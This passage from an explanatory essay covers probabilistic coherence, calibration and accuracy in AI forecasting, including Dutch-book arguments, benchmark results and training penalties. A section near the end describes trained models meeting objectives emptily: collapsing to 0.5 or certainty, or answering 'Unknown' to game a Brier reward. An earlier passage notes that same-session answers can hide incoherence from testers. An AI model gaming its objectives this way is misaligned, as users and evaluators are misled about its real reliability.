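|---|---|---|---|
| Old, earth | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Old, concrete | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| New, earth | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| New, concrete | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

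Both forecasters are calibrated and have the same average Brier score, and neither can be made to lose for certain on this one question. But one gives the operator of an old concrete dam a probability of 0.07, and the other gives 0.03. An AI that switched between the two methods would be exploitable, because a bettor could buy tickets from it at 0.03 and sell them back at 0.07, for a sure profit of 0.04 per ticket.

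Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein prove in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) that people who accept the same data can't maintain a widespread disagreement of this kind. Their method finds a large group where one forecaster's probabilities are higher than the other's, and checks how often the event happened there. Among the old concrete dams, one forecast implies 175 failures and the other 75, so the data must contradict at least one of them. The actual number is 125, which contradicts both. Changing both forecasts for this group to 0.05 makes both forecasters more accurate, and doing the same for new earth dams makes them agree about every dam. The process always ends quickly, because each correction improves at least one forecaster's accuracy, and accuracy can improve only so much.

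Roth and colleagues stress that this guarantees that the forecasters agree, not that they are right. Here both still assign 0.07 to old earth dams, of which 9% fail, and 0.03 to new concrete dams, of which 1% fail. They are more accurate than before but no longer calibrated, and their ECE has risen from 0 to 0.01. Another calibration check would correct this.

With limited data, some disagreement can remain, and a particular person or dam may be one of the few cases it affects. Roth and colleagues suggest sending those cases to a panel of experts, which is feasible because there are few of them. Stricter calibration can't entirely remove the disagreement. They cite a 1985 theorem by Dawid that forecasts a program can compute must agree in the limit if they are calibrated on every group a program can pick out. But two such forecasters can still differ substantially on any finite set of cases.

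### Infinitely many claims

With an infinite list of claims, a forecaster can avoid accuracy dominance without avoiding a sure loss, or the reverse.

A lottery draws one positive integer, with none favoured, and a forecaster gives each integer a credence of 0. No finite set of bets can guarantee the forecaster a loss, so de Finetti would call the forecaster coherent. But a bettor who may place infinitely many bets at once can get a ticket on every integer for free, and is sure to collect the winning ticket's payout of 1.

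Schervish and colleagues prove that the same credences are not dominated on the Brier score, where lower is better. The forecaster scores exactly 1 whichever number comes up. Suppose a rival gives the numbers credences q₁, q₂, q₃, …, not all 0, and let d be the sum of their squares. If number i comes up, the rival scores 1 − 2qᵢ + d, which is worse than 1 when qᵢ is below d/2. If d is infinite, the rival always does worse. If d is finite, the rival's credences must shrink towards 0, so all but finitely many are below d/2, and the rival does worse whenever one of the corresponding numbers comes up. The forecaster could decline the bets, but someone who has to state credences can't decline, and no other credences score better in every world.

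Their theorem assumes that the forecaster's expected total error and expected total score are both finite, and it covers only unconditional forecasts. Suppose the endless fair lottery draws a number if a coin lands tails, and an ordinary lottery, with chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, draws it if the coin lands heads. The forecaster gives heads 0.5. Conditional on any particular number, it gives heads 1, because that number had no chance of coming up on tails. A bettor can buy heads at 0.5 and sell it at 1 once the number is known, for a sure profit of 0.5. These forecasts are also accuracy-dominated, since saying 0.75 throughout improves the Brier score by 0.125 in every world.

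Kelley and Neth, in *Accuracy and Infinity*, give an example of the opposite split. A physical process releases a random whole number of units of energy, and a physicist gives "at least N units" a credence of 1/√(N + 1), perhaps because the best available theory recommends it. These credences are coherent, and no finite set of bets can exploit them. But whatever amount is released, every claim with a larger N is false, and the penalties for those claims, 1/(N + 1) each, add up to infinity. A dogmatist who is certain that the answer is 5 units is wrong about only finitely many claims, so the dogmatist has a finite penalty in every world and dominates the physicist.

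The physicist clearly should not become a dogmatist. The more plausible problem is adding up infinitely many penalties at full weight. Kelley reports that James Walsh restored the equivalence between coherence and avoiding dominance by giving the claims weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. These weights keep every total finite, but they make a claim's importance depend on its place in the list.

Nielsen (2022) proves in *Accuracy and Probabilism in Infinite Domains* that incoherent credences are dominated however many claims there are, if the score meets three conditions. One condition is that no coherent set of credences can have an unlimited penalty. Suitable scores are hard to find, and one of Nielsen's examples scores coherent credences on only four claims and ignores the rest. De Finetti's betting argument avoids this difficulty because it considers only finitely many bets at a time.

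This disagreement should not worry the dam's operator, because an AI answers only finitely many questions. Any incoherence in an infinite set of credences also appears in some finite subset. The disagreement matters more for theories that evaluate an infinite list of credences.

### The verdicts side by side

In this table, "sorted" means the tester checks each question separately. For the two infinite lists, the tester checks calibration on longer and longer stretches of each list, in order.

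| Forecaster | Avoids a sure loss? | Avoids dominance? | Calibrated? | Reason for the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0333 for every question | No | No | Yes when pooled, no when sorted | Pooling hides errors that cancel out |
| 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 | Yes | Yes | No | Only calibration looks at outcomes |
| Certain of a flood | Yes | Yes | No | Only calibration looks at outcomes |
| 0.02, 0.03 and 0.03 | No | No | No (ECE 0.0067) | See the repair below |
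| The same, after repair | Yes | Yes | No (ECE 0.0089) | The total improves while two of the three forecasts get worse |
| Sorting dams by age or by material | Yes for each, no for an AI that switches | Yes for each, no for an AI that switches | Yes for each | Each averages over different dams |
| 0 for every number in an endless lottery | Only if bets are finite in number | Yes | Yes, in the limit | A bettor can decline to bet, but a forecaster must give a number |
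| 1/√(N + 1) for "at least N units" | Yes, if bets are finite in number | No | Yes, in the limit | Infinitely many small penalties add up to infinity |

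## How do language models fare against each standard?

Language models break the laws of probability when people ask them related questions one at a time. Even so, the best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as expert human forecasters on the kinds of questions where researchers have compared them. There is less evidence about calibration, because developers rarely publish calibration results.

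### How much could a bettor make?

Andrews and Sarkar measured arbitrage profit, the profit a bettor can guarantee per unit staked, for 15 language models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They drew 50 trading days from the second half of 2025 and two stocks for each day. They gave each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range or combination of ranges. The four ranges, divided at zero and at one standard deviation on either side, combine into 14 events, such as "a small gain" or "anything but a large loss". They asked each question in a separate session, as if it came from a different user.

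The average profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. For comparison, the dam figures of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.03 allow a profit of 0.0067. Making Mistral's 14 answers coherent would typically require changing at least one of them by about 0.2.

The mistakes can look just like the dam AI's. In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small loss, 0.3833 to a small gain, and 0.8167 to one or the other. The last number should have been 0.7833, the sum of the first two.

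A model designed to produce probabilities does better than a general one but is still incoherent. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that answers questions with a probability instead of text. They used 100 pairs of sentences, where the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and 60 medical research questions, where the answer is yes, no or inconclusive. For each pair or question, they asked Jev whether each of the three possible labels applied and, separately, whether it did not.

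Those two answers should add up to 1. Jev's sums missed by 0.064 on average, which is an arbitrage profit of 0.032. Jev gives slightly different answers when someone repeats a question, but that variation alone would produce an average miss of only about 0.013. The open-weight language model Qwen3.8-27B missed by 0.122 when it stated its probabilities in words.

Jev did worse when all three labels were involved. Its probabilities for them added up to 1.14 on average, and in 159 of the 160 cases they added up to more than 1. A bettor who sold it a third of a ticket on each label would make about 0.047 per case on average. Jev tends to give too much probability to any single label, and the total includes this error once for each of the three labels.

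### Linked questions and stray remarks

The figure of 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B comes from simple questions about one stock on one day. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two stocks, such as how likely both were to make a small gain, the profit rose by 0.0024.

Some increase was likely, because adding claims can never lower the profit. Another comparison therefore used sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the questions were linked. In the linked sets, some of the joint probabilities had to sum to the probability of a single claim in the set. The profit from the linked sets was 0.001 higher for pairs of stocks and 0.002 higher for pairs of days, so the logical connections cause some of the increase.

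Irrelevant remarks made a bigger difference. Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the person asking, and some notes raised the profit about tenfold. Two of the most harmful were a gut feeling that the probability was around 70% and a remark that the person felt optimistic. Even "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" raised the profit significantly. A pull towards 0.7 would explain part of the increase, because an event and its opposite can't both have a probability near 0.7.

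Relevant information did not always help either. Telling the model how often past returns had landed in each range lowered the profit, but telling it to count the returns itself and start from those frequencies raised the profit considerably. A news headline about the company also raised the profit.

When Andrews and Sarkar asked about a single trading day two, five or ten years ahead, the profit was between 0.007 and 0.008.

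### When near-certainty hides the errors

Matta and colleagues used two-step questions, such as where the director of a particular film was born. Someone who can answer the whole question can also answer the second step once they know who the director is. The researchers therefore required a model to be no more confident in its answer to the whole question than in its answer to the second step.

Researchers measured the confidence of one model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, in three ways. They asked the model to state its confidence, they asked it whether an answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to the word "True", and they sampled 16 answers to the same question and took the share that agreed.

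Confidence measured by sampling broke the requirement on 31% of questions. Stated confidence broke it on only 4.9%, but that is because it was nearly always close to 1, which left little room for one number to exceed the other. Stated confidence failed badly on another check. When Matta and colleagues added up the model's confidence in every different answer it had given to a question, the total differed from 1 by about 5 on average, as it would for a model that was certain of six incompatible answers.

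However, the 31% probably overstates the incoherence, because some failures come from wrong beliefs about the first step and some from sampling noise. Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to a film's director being a certain Frenchwoman, and almost 100% to her having been born in Paris. If it is then told that the director was actually a man it has little information about, it should become much less certain of the director's birthplace. It would fail the test without breaking any law of probability. Sampling adds noise because a share based on 16 answers can easily be off by 0.1.

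### Calibration

Near-certain answers are also poorly calibrated. On 1,500 short factual questions, the root-mean-square gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy, which gives large gaps extra weight, was 0.78. A model that was always certain and right about one time in five would have a similar gap. Measuring confidence by sampling gave a much smaller gap of 0.25, though that is still large.

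A method can also score well on calibration while taking little account of the model's answer. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a method that bases its confidence on the difficulty of the question and ignores the answer. The method's expected calibration error was only 0.01, although it could not distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. They also tested five real methods on nine language models. Some well-calibrated methods gave different confidence when the prompt was reworded, or did not change it when the answer changed.

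Developers publish little about how well calibrated their newest models are. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews technical reports and model cards for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None reported calibration, though all reported dozens of other results. The earlier GPT-4 report did include calibration. The paper describes its review as an illustration, so it may have missed isolated cases.

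Some evidence on forecasts of real events comes from Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting tournaments for AI systems, or "bots". *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of 11 Metaculus analyses, reports that when Metaculus adjusted the bots' past forecasts with a curve fitted to the outcomes, the average Brier score on yes-or-no questions improved by 0.016. Such a correction can't gain more than the average squared gap between forecast and frequency, so the typical gap must have been at least about 0.13. Those forecasts came from early tournaments, and many bot makers now include such a correction in their systems.

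Calibration can occasionally be checked without knowing any outcomes. Exactly one of Jev's three labels applies to each text, so one in three statements that a given label applies is true. Jev gave these statements an average probability of 0.38, so Li and colleagues could tell without looking at the correct labels that its probabilities were too high on average.

### Accuracy against expert forecasters

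Two series of tests compare AI systems with expert forecasters on real events. One is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its experts are superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In October 2025, the best language model had a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

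By July 2026 that gap had largely closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time.

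The comparison is indirect because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to adjust statistically for differences between the questions. The institute planned to collect new predictions from superforecasters in autumn 2026.

Many of the questions also come from prediction markets, and the forecasters are given the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had scored worse than they would have by copying that price. None had reliably beaten it, including the superforecasters and Cassi's system. A good score on these questions may be better evidence of when a system defers to the market than of its own judgement.

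Metaculus makes a more direct comparison by having a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions at about the same time. To score the bots on a yes-or-no question, it divides the probability they gave to what happened by the probability the professionals gave it, takes the natural logarithm, and multiplies by 100. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

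| Tournament | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots would score −20 if they gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.41 when the professionals gave it 0.50, and −0.26 if they gave it 0.499.

The professionals' lead in the last two tournaments could easily have been due to chance. For spring, Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gave a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37 for the difference between them and the bots, based on 99 questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts, while the bots had an hour and a half. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) ranked people and bots together, and individual professionals still took the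 top four places.

AI systems appear to do better in a different Metaculus tournament, the open Metaculus Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of its top ten places, including first, on 20 August 2026. De Neufville works with a company that competes in these tournaments.

These results put the best AI systems roughly level with expert forecasters. But the best systems aren't plain language models. Cassi's breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news, and combines the forecasts of several models. In spring, the best of Metaculus's own bots, which use a single standard prompt, came 18th out of 173. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems.

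Alexander also points out that these are ordinary forecasting questions. It is less clear how well AI systems can answer conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

### Are the more coherent models also more accurate?

Among Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models, those with lower arbitrage profits usually had better Brier scores. The rank correlation was 0.91, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order. By contrast, the correlation was zero among the economists who estimated the risk of prostate cancer.

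The models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, while the largest arbitrage profit was about 100 times the smallest. This is partly because daily stock returns are hard to predict. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew the curve and nothing else would expect a score of about 0.205. Most of each model's score therefore comes from randomness that no forecaster could remove, whereas a coherent forecaster's arbitrage profit is exactly zero.

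For the same reason, telling models apart takes less data with arbitrage profit. It showed a clear difference between the models in 101 of the 105 pairs, compared with 32 for the Brier score. However, some of the models may have seen the later stock prices in their training data, which could improve both accuracy and coherence.

An earlier study, by Paleka and colleagues in December 2024, found a weaker and less even relationship. They tested forecasters built on eight language models, using questions from prediction websites and questions written from news articles. Some of their ten checks were simple, such as whether the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. Others involved conditional probabilities, such as whether the probability of P multiplied by the probability of Q given P equals the probability of both P and Q.

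This table shows how strongly inconsistency on some of those checks went with a worse Brier score. It uses their logarithmic measure of arbitrage.

| Check | Prediction websites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "P and Q" against P and Q separately | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "P or Q" against P and Q separately | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

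The negative figures mean that, on the news questions, forecasters that did better on those checks were somewhat less accurate. A model's error rate on a general knowledge exam correlated at 0.55 and 0.38 with its Brier score, not far below the figures for all ten checks together. Much of the relationship between the checks and accuracy may be due to better models doing better on the checks and also forecasting more accurately.

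The models in that study are now old. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed more than half of the negation checks, each time by at least as much as if it had given 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by making them more consistent. Their program asked the model about a claim and related claims, moved the answers to the nearest consistent set, and reported the adjusted answer for the original claim. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the repair, but not reliably more accurate. The theorems about repairs allow this, because they guarantee only a better total score across all the claims, and here only the original claim was scored.

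### The model or the way of asking?

Andrews and Sarkar point out that they measured a model's answers, which may not correspond to anything the model believes. An arbitrage profit therefore may not measure how incoherent the model's beliefs are.

Li and colleagues measured Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities both by asking the model to state them and by reading off the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its reply. With the first-word method, the probabilities of a claim and its negation missed a total of 1 by 0.293 on average, more than twice the miss for stated probabilities. The errors also went in opposite directions. The model rejected both a claim and its negation in 196 of 480 cases by the first-word method. With stated probabilities, it rejected both in only 10 cases and accepted both in 47. One set of beliefs can't explain both patterns, so at least one method misrepresents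 whatever the model believes.

When a model fails a coherence test, either its beliefs are incoherent or the method of measuring them is inaccurate. Matta and colleagues sensibly hold that a tester should blame the beliefs only if the method gives the same result when the wording changes. Their own sampling method doesn't meet this condition, because rewording a question changed the measured confidence by 0.16 on average. They nevertheless attribute the 31% failure rate to the model, which their rule doesn't allow.

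Random variation is easier to rule out as a cause of incoherence. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of Andrews and Sarkar's questions, so averaging repeated answers removed little of its incoherence.

When GPT-OSS-120B saw all 14 events in one session, the arbitrage profit available from its answers fell almost to zero. The model can evidently give coherent answers about these events, but doesn't when it answers each question without seeing the others. By contrast, sending Jev all ten questions about a text in one request changed its answers no more than repeating a question did.

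Asking an AI related questions in one session can hide incoherence from someone testing it, because the model can make later answers fit earlier ones, whether or not the earlier ones were right. If the dam's operator asks about flood, earthquake and "either" in one session, the AI may add its first two numbers to get the third. The answers are then coherent, but if the AI would have given 0.03 for "either" in a separate session, the operator doesn't find out that its estimates conflict.

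## What happens when an AI is trained to meet one of the standards?

Most of a language model's training consists of predicting text, which a model can do perfectly without having a single credence for each claim.

### Two authors who disagree

Dragonevskiy imagines a collection of texts, half by each of two authors. One always writes that a certain claim is true, and the other always writes that it is false. Each author uses their own style in a share (1 + ρ)/2 of their texts and the other's style in the rest, so each style makes up half the collection.

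When a predictor sees a question about the claim, its best estimate that the text will go on to affirm it is the chance that the first author is writing. By Bayes' rule, this is

½ × (1 + ρ)/2 ÷ ½ = (1 + ρ)/2 in the first author's style, and

½ × (1 − ρ)/2 ÷ ½ = (1 − ρ)/2 in the second author's style.

The two answers differ by ρ. Suppose engineers write that a dam is safe, campaigners write that it isn't, and each group uses its usual style 80% of the time. Then ρ is 0.6, and the predictor gives "safe" a probability of 0.8 in engineers' prose and 0.2 in campaigners' prose. A bettor who sells a ticket at 0.80 and buys one at 0.20 keeps 0.60 whether or not the dam is safe, or 0.30 per unit staked. A larger model or more text of the same kind wouldn't narrow the gap, because this predictor is already as good as a text predictor can be.

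One can fairly object that the predictor has done nothing irrational, since style is evidence about who is writing and a predictor that ignored it would predict worse. Dragonevskiy accepts this, but replies that a user's choice of language or question format is no evidence about the dam. Although the predictor's number is a good estimate of what the writer would say, it is a poor estimate of whether the dam is safe.

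This reply is convincing, but Dragonevskiy then claims that only an extra term in the training objective can close the gap. A developer could also have a program rewrite every question in one standard style before the model sees it. That would stop the bettor, although the answer would still depend on which style the developer picked.

An earlier argument, from Goldstein's *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, doesn't depend on style. Goldstein considers a model that is undecided between three opinions, each coherent, about two claims that can't both be true.

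| Weight the model gives the opinion | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

If the model always writes the most probable number, it answers 30%, 40% and 30%, and a bettor using $100 tickets is certain to win $40 from it. Averaging the opinions by weight would give 21%, 25% and 46%, which are coherent, so the incoherence comes from writing the most probable number instead of the average. The word "never" in the title is too strong for a model that has had further training, because the argument would not apply to one that had learned to write "21%" nearly every time.

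### Penalising exploitability

Andrews proposes using arbitrage profit as a training penalty. A developer can calculate this profit without knowing any outcomes, and so could apply the penalty to claims that nobody has checked.

Dragonevskiy tried this on small open-weight models. Before this training, a bettor trading between Russian and English versions of the same question could make 0.15 per unit staked from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 0.064 from the 7-billion-parameter version. This fits the two-author argument, but Dragonevskiy noticed it only afterwards. The planned measure, of incoherence within one format, was so low that the project should have ended under the original plan.

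The first training experiment taught the 1.5-billion-parameter model yes-or-no facts, with a penalty equal to the most a bettor could make by trading a claim against its negation, or one wording of a question against another. On new claims, the typical profit from the negation trades fell from 0.237 to 0.003.

But the models from two of the four runs did no better than guessing on questions that required chaining comparisons, such as who is oldest. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse. Either every credence was 0.5, or the credences were extreme and consistent with each other but were no longer related to the truth.

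The theorems about repairs don't rule this out, because they cover only steps towards the nearest coherent credences. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to a true claim and 0.3 to its negation, for a Brier score of 0.10. The nearest repair, 0.8 and 0.2, lowers the score to 0.08, which is better. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 also bring the penalty to zero, but they score 0.50, and credences of 0 and 1 score 2. Training adjusts weights that all the model's answers share, so it may not move the credences to the nearest coherent ones.

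Dragonevskiy then added a Brier penalty on claims whose truth was known. This table gives the median profit from negations and the mean profit from trading between formats, both on new claims.

| Training | Runs | Negations | Between formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts only | 10 | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and exploitability penalty | 4 | 0.003 | 0.043 |
| Facts and Brier penalty | 10 | 0.118 | 0.137 |
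| Facts and both penalties | 10 | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

With both penalties, eight of the ten runs stayed healthy, and one of the other two missed the threshold by one percentage point. The models answered 85% of new factual questions correctly, compared with 83% after training on facts only.

The Brier penalty may not be the only thing that prevented collapse. In the ten-run experiments, Dragonevskiy also saved the model every 200 steps and kept the version with the best mix of accuracy and coherence, which could have screened out some collapses by itself. The exploitability penalty was also weaker in these experiments, but that matters less, since four more runs at its original strength had good average accuracy.

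When Dragonevskiy used the Brier penalty alone, it did not improve consistency between formats. A model that gave every correct answer a probability of 1 would have no gap between formats, but the trained model makes mistakes on new claims. Because the penalty grades each answer separately, it does not train the model to make the same mistake in both formats. Consistency between claims and their negations improved more, probably because the training examples taught the model to give them opposite answers.

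Learning facts also made the model less coherent in some ways. After training on facts only, the average profit on transitivity checks (such as whether A is older than C if A is older than B and B is older than C) rose from 0.004 to 0.020. With both penalties, it fell to 0.0015, although neither penalty covered those checks.

A developer could instead leave the model unchanged and move its answers to the nearest coherent ones afterwards. When Dragonevskiy tried this on the untrained model, the share of correct answers rose from 53% to 61% on negation pairs but fell from 50% to 47% on pairs of differently worded questions. The fall is consistent with the theorems, which guarantee a better Brier score but not more answers on the right side of 0.5.

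### Larger models and another family

At 7 billion parameters, the same training reduced the profit from negations to zero, but one of the four runs collapsed. Four more runs with adjusted penalties were done, and none collapsed, which suggests the settings need retuning for each model size.

The 7-billion-parameter model also shows why a low arbitrage profit can mislead. Even before this training, its typical incoherence within one format was close to zero. But on a scale where 0 is a coin flip and 1 is certainty, it scored close to 1 on almost every kind of question, including ones about made-up people and objects. Near-certainty can hide inconsistency, as it did in the stated confidence that Matta and colleagues measured. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from a different family, was much more confident about real things than fictional ones, so size alone doesn't explain the problem.

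Dragonevskiy repeated the training on Phi-3.5-mini, with six runs for each method. The profit between formats fell by about half, from 0.125 to 0.061, and accuracy on new facts rose from 78% to 82%. This makes it less likely that the effect is specific to Qwen2.5. But one researcher ran all these experiments, using models of at most 7 billion parameters and questions built from templates. It is not yet known whether the method works on the free-form questions people ask an AI.

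*Rethinking LLM Confidence*, by Matta, Naphade and Zou, provides some independent support for penalising exploitability directly. It introduces Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation, which penalises a model for the Dutch books its answers allow on four kinds of logically related questions. This method made models more coherent than Brier-score training did, both on questions like those in training and on different ones. The result agrees with Dragonevskiy's finding that a Brier penalty alone leaves much of the incoherence. But the comparison is about coherence, which only the exploitation penalty targets, so it doesn't establish which method an operator should prefer.

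*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) targets consistency over time. A coherent reasoner can't expect its credence to move in a particular direction, because that expectation would be a reason to change the credence now. When the researchers had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, the probabilities drifted at first and then settled. Fine-tuning the models to be consistent with themselves greatly reduced the drift without making them less accurate.

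### Rewarding accuracy instead

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, the model isn't rewarded for expressing doubt. *Know When You’re Wrong* (2026) argues that this kind of training makes models overconfident, whereas fine-tuning on example answers tends to produce calibrated confidence.

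A proper scoring rule is the natural remedy. *Rewarding Doubt* uses the logarithmic score as the reward, so a model that earned the highest possible reward would be perfectly calibrated.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions generated from news reports, such as which country would host the COP30 climate summit. The model gave its best guess and a probability that the guess was right. Its reward was a version of the Brier score plus one point for a correct guess. After training, the model was better calibrated on forecasts and also on general knowledge and science questions.

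It also became somewhat more coherent, although nothing in the reward mentioned coherence. On the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues devised, its average score on their logarithmic measure of arbitrage fell from 0.031 to 0.026. That is a reduction of 15%. (The main text gives 44%, which doesn't match the detailed results.)

Results on individual checks varied widely around the average. Violations fell by 75% on the check that compares "P and Q" with P and Q separately, but rose by 46% on negation, from 0.043 to 0.063. That rise is like a model going from assigning probabilities of 0.5 to a claim and 0.70 to its negation to assigning 0.5 and 0.74. Nearly all the training questions asked for a short written answer, usually a person's name or a place, and only about 2,000 were yes-or-no questions, so the model had little practice at judging a claim and its opposite. Training on outcomes can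 therefore improve coherence as a side effect, but a developer can't rely on that improvement for any particular kind of question.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that training a model for accuracy conflicts with training it for low calibration error, and proposes separating the two objectives. Chandak and colleagues, however, found that combining a reward for correct guesses with the Brier score gave better accuracy than either alone, without worsening the Brier score. Whether the objectives conflict may depend on how the developer rewards calibration.

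### Meeting a standard emptily

An AI meets a standard emptily if it passes without telling the user anything useful. In Dragonevskiy's collapsed runs, the AI did this by giving everything a credence of 0.5. Dragonevskiy calls such credences coherent, but they pass only simple checks such as negation. If an AI gives 0.5 to flood, 0.5 to earthquake and 0.5 to "either", the arbitrage profit is 0.167. Collapse into certainty is harder to catch, because an AI that is certain of a flood passes every possible coherence check.

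A poorly chosen measure makes it even easier for a model to meet a standard without giving useful probabilities. In *Coherence Under Commitment*, Mohammad and Hasan (2026) gave four small models 204 logic problems in which a statement follows from some premises, conflicts with them, or does neither. They counted a violation only when a model's probabilities for "follows" and "conflicts" added up to more than 1. Qwen2.5-3B had by far the fewest violations, but it committed to an answer on only 15 problems. Its two probabilities added up to 0.115 on average, although the statement did follow or conflict in about 70% of the problems. Nobody had trained it to meet this standard, but a training penalty based on the same measure would reward the same behaviour.

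A model that chooses what it will be scored on can also satisfy an accuracy score without giving informative answers. When Chandak and colleagues used only the Brier score as the reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Under that reward, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 on average, even with honest confidence, and "Unknown" at zero confidence earns 0. Adding a point for a correct guess raises the average to 0.11. The added point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model still does best by reporting its confidence honestly. With this change, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers.

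| Target | Empty way to meet it | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| No sure loss on pairs of claims | 0.5 for everything | Questions about three or more linked claims |
| No sure loss, or no accuracy dominance | Certainty about one arbitrary world | Brier score on known facts |
| Calibration | The average rate every time | Brier score compared with a better-informed forecaster's |
| No drift over time | Never changing any credence | New evidence that ought to change it |
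| Brier score on the model's own guesses | "Unknown" with zero confidence | The share of questions with a real answer |

The Brier score on a fixed list of yes-or-no claims is much harder to satisfy with uninformative probabilities, because a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores clearly worse than a good one. But training on it requires claims with known answers, so a developer who also wants good credences in other claims has to hope that what the model learns carries over to them.

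A developer should also keep some checks out of training, because a model may partly learn the wording of a check instead of the logic behind it. Dragonevskiy tested Phi-3.5-mini with a Russian phrase for "it is false that" that was not in its training data. The typical profit from negations was 0.005 with this phrase, compared with almost exactly zero with the phrase used in training and 0.126 for a model trained only on facts. Most of what the model had learned carried over to the new phrase, but a test that used only the old one would have made the model look better than it was.

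## What can each standard vouch for on a single high-stakes question?

Here, trusting an AI's probability means being willing to act on it as if it were one's own. A dam operator might trust an AI about rainfall but not about concrete, or for low-stakes decisions but not for high-stakes ones. The hardest case is a single decision where a mistake could destroy the dam.

### Letting an expert decide

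Philosophers call this kind of reliance deference. The best-known principle, Reflection, is to adopt whatever credences you learn the expert has. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains why this fails for an expert who isn't certain of being the expert. Once you learn which credences are the expert's, you are sure of something the expert doubts, so you can't adopt all of the expert's credences.

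New Reflection, a popular repair, tells you to adopt the credences the expert would have after learning what the expert's credences are, but this permits too much. Dorst and colleagues describe an "expert" who always gives a probability of 0.2 to whichever of two possibilities is true. Someone undecided between the two can satisfy New Reflection, yet would lose every bet by following this expert.

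"Deference Done Better" proposes that you defer to an expert when, for any decision, you would rather let the expert's probabilities settle it than settle it yourself. The paper proves that this is equivalent to a principle called Total Trust, which requires that, for any quantity and any threshold, if you learn that the expert's estimate is at least the threshold, your own estimate is then at least the threshold too. Both are equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every strictly proper score for estimates.

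Expecting an expert to get a better Brier score than you doesn't justify trusting it at a particular threshold. In one example from the literature, you give a claim a probability of 0.4. You think the expert is equally likely to give it 0.9, in which case it has an 80% chance of being true, or 0.4, in which case it is false. You expect a Brier score of 0.165 from the expert and 0.24 from yourself, and lower is better. But if a precaution is worth taking only above 0.85, following the expert's 0.9 means taking it when the chance is only 0.8.

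These theorems and *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) all assume that the expert's credences are coherent. No bounded AI can satisfy that assumption over a rich enough set of claims, but a decision that depends on one claim doesn't require it. To compare letting the AI decide with deciding alone, the operator needs only their own probability of failure given that the AI's number is above the threshold, and given that it is below.

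Agreeing in advance to let someone decide also differs from following a number you have already heard. The blog post *Local Trust* imagines a forecaster, Alice, who gives rain a probability of 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1. You think rain has a 75% chance when she gives at least 0.75, but only a 70% chance when she gives exactly 0.75. You would do better to let her place your bets on rain than to place them without her, but once you hear her say 0.75, you should bet at 0.70.

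Once the dam's operator has heard the AI's number, the probability that matters is the operator's own probability of failure given that answer. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) supports treating the answer this way, as one reason among others rather than a replacement for the user's own reasons.

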